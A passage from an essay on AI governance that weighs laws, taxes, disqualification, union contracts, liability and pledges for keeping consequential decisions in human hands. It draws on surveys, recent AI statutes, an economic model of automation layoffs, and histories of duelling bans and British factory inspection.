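| Dismissing an employee | Yes | No | Often | Partly | Yes |
| Changing one shift | Slightly | No | No | No | No, a right to complain is enough |
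| Choosing one's own acne cream | No | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Planning a holiday | No | No | No | No | No |

People will disagree about some of these entries. For instance, the word "often" in the row on dismissals is based on the assumption that a worker who wins her job back has still lost wages and perhaps her home.

### What people want to keep

Asking people which decisions they want to keep might seem more democratic. Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents how much of each task they would hand to an AI that could do all of it. For mental health and emotional support, 31.8 per cent of answers were "none", compared with 10.4 per cent for travel. Respondents chose full automation most often for communication, in 25.3 per cent of answers.

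These preferences don't follow the criteria above. With other factors held constant, people who thought a task affected the well-being of those they cared about were no less willing to automate it. Trust in the AI mattered most, with each extra point of trust on a five-point scale associated with about half a point more willingness to automate. People were also somewhat less willing when they feared that automation would make life less fulfilling. That is a poor reason to require others to do a task themselves, even if it is a good reason to choose to do so.

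Only 8.8 per cent of about 2,150 written answers on how the AI should help explicitly included a right to approve or override what it did. The question didn't ask about this directly, so other respondents may have taken it for granted. The respondents also probably liked AI more than most people do, since 62 per cent had a positive view of it. Their answers about their own tasks can't show whether people claiming benefits want a human to decide their claims.

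Private use may matter most to people with little other help. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Most felt more capable because of AI. One man in Singapore used it to learn about autism services for his son, and could then judge whether a clinician was worth the fee. Those with unstable lives and few people to rely on reported the largest gains.

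Some of these gains may be illusory. A business owner kept using a chatbot even though it had promised her a presentation for investors and, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. Four of the nine researchers work at Google, which sells such systems. The users also rarely felt more powerful in society. A German actor who took part said of AI's effects on society, "I can't stop it." Leaving the business owner free to use her chatbot while reserving decisions in public offices for humans would respond both to the gains these users reported and to their sense that AI rarely gave them more power in society.

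### Laws that already reserve decisions

Legislatures have begun to reserve particular decisions, with very different penalties.

| Law | What it reserves | In force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI therapy | Therapeutic decisions and therapeutic conversations with clients | August 2025 | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| California, medical insurance (SB 1120) | Decisions to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | January 2025 | Fines, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime |
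| Arizona, medical insurance (HB 2175) | Refusals on grounds of medical necessity | July 2026 | Ordinary insurance enforcement |
| European Union, data protection | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions | May 2018 | Up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| European Union, platform work | Suspending or ending a platform worker's contract or account | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Each country sets its own |
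| Idaho and Utah, legal personhood | No decision, but AI cannot be a legal person | July 2022 and May 2024 | None |
| California, dismissals (SB 7) | Dismissing or disciplining a worker, which an employer could not have based on software alone | Vetoed October 2025 | Would have been $500 per violation |

The two insurance laws fit the criteria best. They affect what patients are entitled to, and a patient who misses treatment may not get a second chance. They are also narrow, because software may still approve care. If an insurer receives a million requests and approves 90% of them, doctors have to decide only the remaining 100,000. California's law also covers delays and modifications, which insurers could otherwise use instead of denials. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal personally and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, although the rule alone can't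 ensure that the director really thinks about the case.

Europe's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, but allows them if the person explicitly consents, if they are necessary for a contract, or if another law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can still demand that a human step in afterwards. But a lender can ask every applicant to consent, much as a landlord could have asked to see his tenants' ballots if voters had been allowed to waive secrecy. The rule for platform workers has no consent exception, so it comes closer to reserving the decision for humans.

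Illinois's law is the hardest to justify. It stops companies from offering AI therapy to the public and allows licensed therapists to use AI mainly for administrative work and for treatment plans that they review, though people may still use self-help materials. Therapy mostly affects the client, who may have no access to a human therapist, and therapists don't act as a check on power. Illinois has a good reason to stop companies from passing software off as a therapist, but it could have done so by banning only that claim.

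Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood keep them from owning property or suing in their own name. This helps ensure that some person or company remains answerable, but it doesn't stop a company from letting software make all its decisions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that existing American law might let software run a company with no human members. A state that wants to prevent this has to specify which company decisions must involve a human.

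California's vetoed bill reserved dismissals for humans, a decision that meets the criteria, but it also required employers to notify workers about a wide range of software. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the notices would burden firms using harmless tools and that the limits on how employers could use software were too broad. A bill confined to dismissals would have avoided the complaint about notices, though he might still have vetoed it.

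### Utah's staged approach

Utah has taken the opposite approach, letting AI make some medical decisions and relaxing supervision as evidence accumulates. It first allowed one company's system to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. Physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review them after they are issued until the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

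Acne cream is a good place to try this because the patient chooses the service, a bad prescription is usually easy to stop, and dermatologists elsewhere keep their skills. But even if physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. After 500 patients without a serious error, that upper limit drops to about 0.6 per cent, which may be acceptable for treating a rash but would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

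A staged trial can also show when a decision no longer needs to be reserved for humans. If a state reserves insurance refusals because software makes too many mistakes, it could let the software issue trial decisions that doctors check, and drop the rule once the error rate is low enough. The law should specify that rate. No error rate would justify letting software vote in elections, because citizens would lose their means of removing a government even if the software predicted every vote correctly.

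## Choosing between a ban, a tax, a disqualification and an agreement

After choosing which decisions to reserve, the drafter has to choose an instrument that will make people comply. A criminal ban, which seems the obvious choice, can fail badly, as duelling shows. English law treated killing a man in a duel as murder, yet gentlemen fought duels for about two and a half centuries, many of them reluctantly.

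### Why the ban on duelling failed

A gentleman who refused a challenge looked like a coward, and an officer who refused could lose his career. Captain Bernal, a member of Parliament, admitted in March 1844 that he had once helped drive an officer out of a regiment for refusing a duel (*Supply Duelling*, in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates). Another member, William Cowper, thought that duellists seldom wanted revenge and mostly feared disgrace. They were in something close to a collective trap, since refusing would not have disgraced anyone if all gentlemen had refused.

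The law did little to release them. According to Hansard, an MP named Turner complained in a debate that month that juries would not convict because the penalty for murder was death. He counted 172 duels, 91 deaths and only two executions in the reign of George III. If he was right, about one duellist in four died, while the state executed about one killer in 45. The death rate for duellists is probably too high, because duels without injuries were less likely to be recorded. Even so, a man willing to risk being shot had little reason to fear execution.

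Banks (2023) points out in *The Contest in the Courtroom* that duellists or their seconds, the friends who arranged the fight, announced in print that they were going to break the law or already had. Turner wanted a milder penalty for duelling that juries would be willing to impose, and he claimed that forgery had declined after Parliament stopped hanging forgers. His advice also applies to AI. A law that imprisons managers for letting software dismiss staff may produce fewer convictions than one that fines them, and a rule that makes the dismissal void needs no conviction.

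### An honourable reason to refuse

Punishing duelists more often might still not have been enough. In *Social Meaning and Social Norms*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1996) argues that the risk of jail was one more danger for a brave man to face, like a more accurate pistol. Accepting a challenge still showed courage, and refusing still showed fear.

Lessig compares a ban on duelling with a law that disqualifies duellists from public office. Society also expected a gentleman to serve his community, which such a law would prevent him from doing if he fought. A man who refused a challenge might be afraid, or he might be protecting his ability to serve. Onlookers couldn't tell which, so refusing did less damage to his reputation. Francis Bacon, writing under James I, similarly thought that since duels arose from a false idea of honour, the king should punish duellists by taking honours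 away from them.

Several American states disqualified duellists from public office, and Kentucky's officials still swear that they have not fought a duel. But a legislature could exempt people it favoured. After Congressman William Yancey fought a duel in 1845, Alabama's legislature passed a special act that spared him the oath. Disqualification also works only on people who want what they would lose. Sir Robert Peel, the British prime minister, told Turner that the Crown had influence over only a small part of the population. Lessig offers an argument but does not measure whether disqualification reduced duelling.

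Every officer in the British army held a commission that he could lose. The army already had a rule against duelling, but Bernal called it a "dead letter". The Duke of Wellington, who commanded the army, had sent a challenge while he was a minister, and the Secretary at War, Sir Henry Hardinge, had delivered it.

In 1843 Lieutenant Munro killed his brother-in-law, Colonel David Fawcett, in a duel over a trivial insult. Hansard records that the government refused Fawcett's widow a pension and removed Munro from his post. It then issued new Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code, which The Spectator reported in March 1844. These still threatened duellists with dismissal, but they also praised officers who apologised or accepted an apology. If such officers refused a challenge, the Articles cleared them of disgrace because they would "have done their duty as good soldiers". An officer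 who taunted another for refusing could lose his commission.

### How much the rules achieved

Duelling died out in England within about a decade, but the new rules were only part of the reason. In *The taming of the duel*, Shoemaker (2002) studied duels in London between 1660 and 1800. He found that duellists had switched from swords to pistols, which cut the share who died by about two-thirds. He attributed the changes in duelling to a growing dislike of violence and new ideas of honour, and doubted that official bans explained them. Newspapers and courts had also given gentlemen other ways to defend their reputations.

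By 1844 about 360 gentlemen, including admirals and generals, had publicly renounced duelling, and Peel said he relied on public opinion much more than on legislation. Turner saw no decline in duelling. He counted four duels a year in 1838 and 1839, compared with about three a year under George III, but these numbers are too small to establish a trend.

The excuse alone did not stop duelling, either. The United States Army had offered its officers a similar excuse since 1806, and they kept duelling. In England, Lieutenant Henry Hawkey of the Royal Marines killed a man in a duel in 1845, and a jury acquitted him. The last recorded fatal duel in England, in 1852, was between two Frenchmen. This time a court convicted three of the seconds of manslaughter and jailed them for two months, according to a review of Banks's *A Polite Exchange of Bullets*. Most plausibly, the army's rules helped officers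 act on a change of opinion that had already begun.

Some people also feel pressure to delegate because refusing could make them look bad. A doctor who reads every scan herself may look slow or afraid of technology. If her hospital requires doctors to read some scans unaided, she can say she is following the rule. The hospital could also copy the army and forbid managers to mark her down for working unaided. A ministry could refuse contracts to insurers that let software reject treatment, so that caution would look like good business.

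But an excuse removes only the embarrassment of refusing to use AI. A firm that refuses, even for honourable reasons, will still lose customers if a rival's AI does the same work for a third of the price.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Economists usually respond to this kind of pressure with a corrective tax equal to the harm a choice does to others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) calculate one in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving. The worker then has less to spend, but the lost sales are spread across every firm in the industry, so the firm that caused them bears only a small part.

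Suppose an industry has $N$ identical firms. A person does a task for the wage $w$ and an AI system does it for $c$, so automating the task saves $s = w - c$. Workers spend a fraction $\lambda$ of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover a fraction $\eta$ of their lost wages from new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore costs the industry

$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

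in lost spending. Tasks also become harder to automate as a firm goes on, at a rate given by the friction $k$.

A firm acting alone automates until the next task is no longer worth the trouble, counting only its own share of the lost spending, $\ell/N$. If all the firms acted together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole of $\ell$. The shares of tasks they automate are

$$\alpha_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k},$$

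and the gap between them is

$$\frac{\ell\,(1-1/N)}{k}.$$

These formulas hold as long as both shares lie between 0 and 1.

The model's profit formula is $s\alpha - \ell\bar\alpha - k\alpha^2/2$, where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks a firm automates, $\bar\alpha$ is the industry's average, $s$ is the wage minus the AI cost, $\ell$ is the lost spending per task and $k$ is the friction. If the wage is 1, the AI cost 0.3, the lost spending 0.35, the friction 1 and there are ten firms, each firm automates $0.7 - 0.035 = 66.5$ per cent of its tasks, although 35 per cent would maximise their joint profit. Each firm automates more than this because it bears only a tenth of the lost spending it causes.

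| What the firms do | Profit per task, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| All ten automate 66.5 per cent | 0.012 each |
| All ten automate 35 per cent | 0.061 each |
| One firm keeps to 35 per cent while nine automate 66.5 per cent | −0.038 for the one |
| One firm automates 66.5 per cent while nine keep to 35 per cent | 0.111 for the one |

Competition destroys about four-fifths of what the owners could have gained, and workers lose wages too. But a firm that holds back alone ends up worse off than if no firm had automated.

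The corrective tax is $\ell(1-1/N)$, or 0.315 per automated task, because each firm already bears the other 0.035. The tax lowers the saving per task from 0.7 to 0.385, so each firm chooses to stop automating at 35 per cent.

Whether firms gain from the tax depends on who receives the revenue. If the government returns it in equal shares to the firms, each earns the full 0.061. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend it on the displaced workers, through wage insurance or retraining. Each firm would then pay about 0.11 per task and end at −0.049, which is worse than with no tax, unless the workers' extra spending made up the difference. A legislature should therefore expect firms to oppose a tax even if it gets them out of a trap.

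In this model, a universal basic income would not change the firms' choice, because it raises everyone's spending by the same amount whether or not a firm automates. Nor would a tax on profits, which takes the same percentage either way and so leaves the most profitable choice the same. Giving workers shares in the firms, another popular alternative, narrows the gap but does not close it.

### What the tax leaves out

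The size of the tax depends heavily on how soon displaced workers find new jobs. If workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30 per cent of their lost wages, the lost spending is 0.35. If they recover 80 per cent, the lost spending falls to 0.1 and the tax to 0.09. If they all find better-paid work, firms automate too little and the state should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider that unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

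The lost spending may also return through lower interest rates. When income shifts from workers to owners, who save more of it, rates should fall until somebody borrows the savings and spends them. In the June 2026 version of the paper, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this would remove the case for the tax in an economy without frictions. They think the tax is justified if interest rates are already too low to fall much further, as in many rich countries in the 2010s, or if displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings. These are serious conditions for a tax on a whole economy, and the paper's single-industry model cannot test whether either one holds.

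A third difficulty matters more for gradual disempowerment. Suppose AI becomes so easy to install that the friction falls from 1 to 0.3. Both formulas then give more than 100 per cent, so firms would automate every task whether they acted separately or jointly, and the tax would have no gap to correct. For this case, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits. That might keep people comfortable, but they would depend on payments from a state that no longer needed their work, as Kulveit and colleagues warned.

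The model measures lost customers, but people can lose influence without any firm losing a customer. A legislator who lets an AI system choose her votes would owe no tax because she lays nobody off. A car wash that replaces its staff with brushes would owe a good deal, even though few people would feel less able to govern themselves as a result.

Lost influence also has no agreed price. The experiments on TikTok valued a shared loss by what people said they would pay to avoid it. But rich people can offer more, so the same method would value their say in public life more highly than poor people's.

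A tax can also mislead people about whether the taxed activity is acceptable. Lessig reports an argument by the legal scholar Dan Kahan that people may see a fine as the price of doing something rather than a condemnation of it. That is not a problem for a tax on layoffs, which is meant to leave firms free to automate if they pay. But no court should be able to buy the right to let a machine pass prison sentences. A legislature can make a tax high enough to work as a ban, as the United States did in 1912 with matches made from poisonous phosphorus, but then it may as well consider a ban.

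Other proposals for taxing automation have mostly stalled. Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that a robot doing a worker's job should be taxed at a similar level to the worker, and the European Parliament rejected a call for a robot tax the same year. South Korea took the smaller step of reducing a tax break for firms that invested in automation.

South Korea's approach avoids the problem of defining a robot. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent but equipment and software at about 5 per cent. A government could remove some of that advantage before trying to count automated tasks. This would reduce the tax incentive to replace workers, though it would not reserve any decision for humans.

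### Agreements between unions and employers

Workers may be able to negotiate a limit that a tax office could not calculate. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios may not count AI as a writer or require a writer to use it. A writer may still choose to use AI if the studio agrees. The actors' contract that year required studios to get a performer's consent and pay the performer before making a digital replica of them.

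These contracts mostly give people a right to refuse, so they place few limits on dissenters. An actor who wants to sell her replica still can. The contracts also give everybody else something like the officers' excuse, because a writer who turns down AI is using a right that all her colleagues have.

Dockworkers have gone further with the contract their union ratified in February 2025, which keeps fully automated equipment out of ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts until 2030. Employers may introduce partly automated machines if they protect jobs. On the Pacific coast, another dockworkers' union accepted mechanisation in 1960 in return for guaranteed earnings and early pensions. The two unions responded very differently to the same kind of loss, and each could do so because its own members would bear it.

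Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that bargaining can close the gap in their model. A firm that bargains with its own workers still ignores the customers its rivals lose when it automates. A pact among firms would have to include all of them, and they could not see whether the others complied. But a union that bargains with a whole industry avoids much of this problem, because its members work inside every firm and can strike or take a breach to arbitration. Ports are especially suitable because automated cranes are easy to see, whereas it is much harder to catch a studio executive who presents a chatbot's plot as his own.

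Agreements also leave out most people. Only about 6 per cent of American workers in private firms belong to a union, and people who claim benefits or ship goods take no part in the negotiations. A pact between firms without a union might also be unlawful. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that rivals could lawfully agree to cap automation, but a competition authority might well treat an agreement to keep costs up as a cartel.

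### Liability and pledges

A liability rule leaves firms free to delegate but makes them pay when this harms someone. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. From 9 December 2026, European Union countries must apply new product liability rules that cover software.

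Suppose an insurer saves €20 per claim by letting software decide, but the software wrongly refuses three more claims in every 1,000 than a person would. Each mistake costs the victim €10,000, so delegating adds €30 of expected harm per claim. If every victim recovers her loss, it is cheaper for the insurer to keep a person in charge. If only one victim in five sues, the insurer expects to pay €6 per claim, so it delegates. Liability therefore works best when victims know what happened to them and can afford to sue. It cannot do much about gradual disempowerment, because no claimant could prove that one firm's software had measurably reduced her influence.

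A voluntary agreement is the mildest option. If five of the ten firms in the layoff model agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would automate 52.5 per cent of their tasks and earn 0.021 per task, up from 0.012. The five firms outside the agreement would earn 0.036 per task without giving anything up, so each member would have a reason to leave.

Pledges can still work if people reward those who keep them. The American Authors Guild lets authors put a certificate on books that a human wrote, and Dove has promised not to use AI images in place of real women in its advertisements. Both appeal to customers who prefer human work. A pledge also has to be well known. Turner praised the society of officers and gentlemen who had renounced duelling, but found that twenty of his fellow members of Parliament had never heard of it.

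### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Effect | Cost to dissenters | Likely evasion | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Strong if courts will enforce it | High, since nobody can buy an exemption | A person signs whatever the software proposes | Inspectors need records of who decided |
| Tax | Reduces delegation without ending it; needs a price for the harm | Moderate, since they can pay and carry on | Firms relabel tasks, or start without staff to replace | Tax officials need payroll and software records |
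| Disqualification | Strong for people who want the office, licence or contract; none for others | High for them, none for others | Special waivers, or delegation through a subcontractor | Low if it relies on a sworn statement, which is also easy to falsify |
| Union agreement | Strong where one contract covers the industry | Low if it gives a right to refuse, higher if it bans machines | Work moves to firms without a union | Low for the state, since workers do the checking |
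| Liability | Good for errors with identifiable victims | Low, since they pay only for harm | Victims never learn of the error, or the firm can't pay | Low until somebody sues |
| Pledge | Weak unless customers or colleagues care | None, since they need not join | Members leave or cheat quietly | None |

A ban is the best way to prevent software alone from refusing disability benefits, because an agency should not be able to pay to break the rule. The law can treat such refusals as void, much as the secret ballot made a bought vote worthless to the buyer, and reserve criminal penalties for officials who falsify the record. Liability can then compensate claimants who suffered in the meantime.

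The chamber could make legislators ineligible for the committee seat they are competing for if they let AI draft their amendments. A member who wrote her own could then tell voters who found her slow that using AI would have made her ineligible. The rule should allow no waivers, given how easily Alabama's legislature excused Yancey.

A tax or a union agreement is better suited to layoffs than a ban is, because most people want some automation but disagree about how much. A government that can't estimate how much spending is lost when workers are laid off could begin by removing tax breaks for replacing them, and leave the rest to bargaining where unions are strong enough.

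## Inspecting firms: the record of the factory laws

A ban or a tax on delegation does little if nobody can tell whether firms obey it. The British Parliament had this problem when it regulated textile mills. It first limited working hours in 1802, but did not write a limit that inspectors could easily check until 1850.

### Why one mill could not shorten its day

A mill owner paid for his building and machines whether they ran or not. Suppose they cost him £120 a week, and each hour of running earned him £2 after wages and cotton. At 69 hours a week, he would make a profit of £18. If he cut his hours to 60 while his rivals still ran 69, he would make no profit. But if every mill cut its hours, less yarn would reach the market and the price would rise. Once he earned £2.30 an hour after wages and cotton, he would make £18 again.

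Employers described the same difficulty. In an 1860 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Bleaching and Dyeing Works Bill*, Lord Ashley reported that Scottish bleachers wanted shorter hours but could not have them "unless others in the trade did the same". Another member, Cobbett, quoted an official report that many masters would welcome a legal limit as "a valid plea" against merchants who wanted goods in a hurry. The army had given officers who refused a duel the same kind of excuse. A parliamentary committee had already asked bleachers to shorten their hours voluntarily, but Cobbett cited the records of a Scottish dye works where women and young people had worked 17½ hours on a Monday that same month.

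Some owners probably overestimated what they would lose from a shorter day. Robert Gardner cut the day at his Preston mills from 12 hours to 11 in 1844, and a year later he was getting the same output at the same cost. But an owner could not know whether this would work in his own mill without trying it, and he could lose his customers if the trial failed.

### What the laws required

| Law | Whom it covered | Main limits | Who checked |
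|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in cotton and woollen mills | 12 hours a day | Two visitors in each county |
| 1833 | Under-18s in most powered textile mills | No work under age 9; 9 hours a day under 13; 12 hours a day under 18 | Four paid inspectors |
| 1844 | Women as well | Women treated like under-18s; children usually 6½ hours | Inspectors and sub-inspectors |
| 1847 | Women, and young people aged 13 to 18 | 10 hours a day | The same |
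| 1850 | The same | Work only from 6 to 6, or 7 to 7, with 1½ hours for meals; Saturday finish at 2 | The same, and anyone with a clock |

None of these laws limited the hours of adult men. But men could seldom keep a mill running after the women and children had gone home, so their day usually shortened too. The socialist writer Sidney Webb points out in *The Regulation of the Hours of Labour* that Parliament understood this when it passed the 1847 law.

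### Four inspectors and 4,200 mills

The 1802 law required local magistrates to appoint two visitors each year who had no connection with the mills. The *Factories Act 1833* stated that this provision was "not duly carried into execution", and that owners had evaded the limits partly because no officer had the special duty of enforcing them. Parliament had passed other laws between 1802 and 1833, but these also lacked any means of enforcement, according to UK Parliament.

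The 1833 Act created four inspectors. They could enter a mill by day or night while it was running, question anyone there under oath, and demand a register of the children's hours. But Britain had about 4,200 textile mills in 1838, or more than 1,000 for each inspector. An inspector who visited two every working day would have needed nearly two years to see them all. The Act barred his assistants, called superintendents, from the rooms where manufacturing took place.

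Honest assistants were also hard to find. *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) describes a superintendent named Daniel Webster who took money from mill owners and twice got himself moved to another region before he lost his post. The inspectors themselves dined with owners and borrowed their carriages, and at first they had to pay for travel out of their £1,000 salaries. Leonard Horner, the most determined of the four, ordered his superintendents in 1837 to refuse any share of the fines, although the Act let a court give half of each fine to whoever brought the complaint. He later won them travel expenses and pensions. By 1847 the inspectorate cost £11,614 a year, or roughly £2 10s for each mill.

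The inspectors had too much power in one respect. Each could write binding rules, look for breaches and convict offenders, and nobody could appeal except in forgery cases. A law like that fails the liberal test of court review. In 1844 Parliament took away the inspectors' power to make rules and try cases, and they went on to enforce stricter limits without it.

### False ages and friendly magistrates

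Few working families could prove a child's age in 1833, because England did not begin civil registration of births until 1837. The Act therefore required a surgeon to certify that a child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. A big child of eight could pass, and an owner could look for a surgeon who didn't examine children closely. In response, the inspectors had by 1840 taken control of which surgeons could issue certificates.

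Owners could also claim that a child found in the mill late in the day was not working. But if a child stayed in a room with machinery for longer than the legal hours, the Act made the owner liable as if he had employed her for all of that time, so the inspector did not have to prove that she had done any work. A modern law could similarly presume that software refused an insurance claim if the insurer has no record of who refused it.

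Magistrates were a harder problem, because many owned mills or knew people who did. In June 1837 Horner prosecuted the Ashworths, a prominent cotton family near Bolton, whose members sat beside the magistrates in court. The magistrates dismissed three charges and convicted on three, imposing the minimum fine of £3 in total, plus £2 11s in costs. A mill that gained £1 a week from illegal child labour would have needed ten such convictions a year before obeying the law became cheaper.

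Horner prosecuted the Ashworths again in 1840 and produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates acquitted the firm, ruling that it had not been wilfully or grossly negligent, and fined the child's father £1. In 1849 Horner complained that the magistrates had supported him in one of seven prosecutions. Some courts were also lenient when trade was poor. An official list reproduced by The National Archives shows that William Kirk of Burnley paid £3 plus £1 in costs for employing two young people without certificates, and that a further summons against him lapsed "in consideration of the state of trade".

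### Shifts that nobody could add up

The relay system was the evasion that did most to change the law. Under the 1833 Act, young people could work between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night, as long as nobody worked more than 12 of those 15 hours. Some owners brought them in for several short stints and sent them out in between, so the machines never stopped. If an inspector found a girl at her machine at eight in the evening, she might have worked nine hours that day or thirteen. To find out, he had to watch her from dawn or trust the owner's register.

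One inspector, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Factory Acts*, said that "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other". He meant that anybody could tell from the lights how long a mill ran, but not how long each person had worked.

The inspectors believed that the 1844 law had banned relays, and a member recalled in an 1850 debate recorded in Hansard that the home secretary had told them in 1845 they were right. But one of the four inspectors, James Stuart, publicly defended relays. In February 1850 the Court of Exchequer ruled in *Ryder v. Mills* that the law's wording was too unclear to punish anyone.

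In 1850, Parliament fixed the hours between which women and young people could work, so finding a woman at her loom at half past seven in the evening was normally enough to prove an offence. The disadvantage for workers was that their legal week rose from 58 hours to 60. The Commons refused, by 160 votes to 159, to put younger children under the same fixed hours, and owners used children in relays to keep men working late until another law closed the gap in 1853. The *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* included a section on regulating hours by a public clock, which stopped owners from gaining a few minutes by adjusting their own.

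### The ruin that did not come

Opponents had said that shorter hours would destroy the industry. Webb and Cox, in *The Eight Hours Day* (1891), claim that every proposal to improve factory conditions since 1802 had met the same objection. In March 1860 John Roebuck, a member of Parliament and a strong believer in free markets, recalled that Lancashire manufacturers had assured him that all their profits came from the last half-hour of the working day. He had "trembled for the manufacturers of England" and voted against limits on hours. He now asked the House whether those manufacturers had suffered, and urged it to extend the law to bleaching and dyeing.

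The manufacturers' calculation assumed that prices, wages and the pace of work would stay the same, but all three changed. It was not absurd, because on those assumptions the last nine hours of the week do earn the entire £18 in the example of the £120 mill.

Sir James Graham had resisted the ten-hour day as home secretary in 1844. Weeks after Roebuck's speech, he told the House he had "a confession to make". Many of the predictions against the factory law had proved false, he said, and the law had helped workers without materially injuring their masters. Hansard confirms both recantations, but they were narrower than later admirers suggested. Roebuck still opposed any limit on the contracts of adult men, and Graham thought Irish bleachers, who worked in the open air, might need a complete exemption. According to Webb, the radical politician John Bright never changed his mind.

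British mills used about 590 million pounds of raw cotton in 1850 and nearly 1,100 million in 1860, and weekly earnings in cotton rose by roughly a fifth over the decade. Free trade and better machines contributed to this, so the figures show only that the law was compatible with rapid growth. When Horner, an inspector who had campaigned for the law, questioned men in Lancashire mills in 1848, about 70 per cent preferred the ten-hour day, though for many it meant lower pay. Their answers are closer to the evidence of a trap that a drafter needs, although Horner's support for the law may have influenced them.

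One prediction was more accurate. According to Hansard, a minister warned in 1836 that fully enforcing the 1833 Act would put 35,000 children out of work. Official returns show that the number of children under 13 in textile mills fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838. Reformers welcomed the change, but many of these children's families had needed the wages.

### What historians dispute

Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, argues that child labour was already declining for economic reasons. He estimates that children made up about 14 per cent of workers in steam mills and 21 per cent in the older water mills, so child labour would have fallen as steam spread. But on these figures, converting every water mill to steam would have lowered the overall share only from 15.9 to 14 per cent, whereas the returns show it falling to 7.9 per cent within three years. Nardinelli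 thinks 14 per cent is probably too high for steam mills, in which case steam could explain more of the fall. Even so, the industry could not have converted that quickly, and the inspectors began enforcing the Act only after the 1835 count.

The fall may also be smaller than it appears. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) matches the records of two large cotton firms with the 1851 census and finds that the census missed a third of the children the firms employed. After correcting only the cotton figures, it estimates that 58,000 children under 13 still worked in textiles. In the Strutt family's mills, children made up 17.9 per cent of the workforce in 1838 and 22 per cent in 1841. The paper concludes that the early laws did little to reduce child employment. But two large firms may not represent the industry, and the census figure probably includes some children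 who worked at home, where the law did not apply.

The number of children employed is a poor measure of the factory laws' effect, because the laws mainly limited hours. Tuttle reports that the share of cotton workers who were under 13 rose from 4.6 per cent in 1850 to 10.4 per cent in 1869. By then these children worked half a day and went to school for the rest, which the law allowed.

Another argument concerns the motives behind the 1833 Act. Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, argues that it suited owners of large steam mills because it fell hardest on competitors who used water power. Water mills stopped in droughts and needed long days afterwards to catch up. The Act let them recover lost time, but only at three hours a week and within six months, so a mill that lost 120 hours to a dry summer could recover about 78. This supports Marvel's view that the Act hurt water mills most,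 though the concession would be odd in a law designed to ruin them. You and Tertzakian likewise suggest that large firms could more easily pay for schools and organise two sets of children. Yet large owners also fought the law. In 1855 their association, with Henry Ashworth as president, petitioned the government to remove Horner.

Historians also disagree about how effectively the inspectors enforced the law. A. E. Peacock argued in 1984 that they had prosecuted successfully. Bartrip challenged this in *Success or failure?* (1985). He and Paul Fenn had earlier argued that the inspectors relied more on persuasion than on the courts. Peacock replied in *Factory Act Prosecutions* (1985), asking in his subtitle whether the two sides really agreed. They may have been measuring different things. If inspectors find 1,000 offences, prosecute 100 and win 80, they win 80 per cent of their cases, but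 92 per cent of the offences go unpunished. Horner himself judged, in a report reproduced by The Peel Web, that most mills fairly observed the main provisions and that many others needed prosecuting.

### Few premises, and no homes

Mills were easier to inspect because they were large and few. Webb noted that every large factory soon became known, whereas the small workshops of East London, where conditions were often worse, "utterly" baffled the inspector. The law regulated work at home only lightly, and inspectors rarely enforced the rules that did apply. Charles Booth, who studied poverty in London, proposed that every manufacturer and every owner of premises used for manufacturing take out a yearly licence at the post office, so that the government could compile a directory of workplaces.

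A limit on AI delegation could begin the same way. A few large insurers, employers and public agencies make many of the decisions worth reserving. The law could exempt households and require these organizations to register any AI system they use in a reserved decision.

### What an inspector of AI could check

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How a firm might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| A register of AI systems used in reserved decisions | Where to look | Leave a system out, or describe it as office software |
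| Logs of what the system proposed and what the firm did | How often people change the result, and how quickly they act | Delete or rewrite entries |
| Payroll and rotas | Whether enough people were at work to make the decisions | Count staff who have other duties |
| A named decision maker for each case | Whom to question under oath | Use the name of someone who never saw the file |

Payroll records are especially useful because a firm has other reasons to keep them accurate. If an agency refuses 6,000 claims in a month and has four officials who each work 140 hours, the officials have less than six minutes for each refusal. If a proper decision takes half an hour, they can have properly decided at most 1,120 of those claims.

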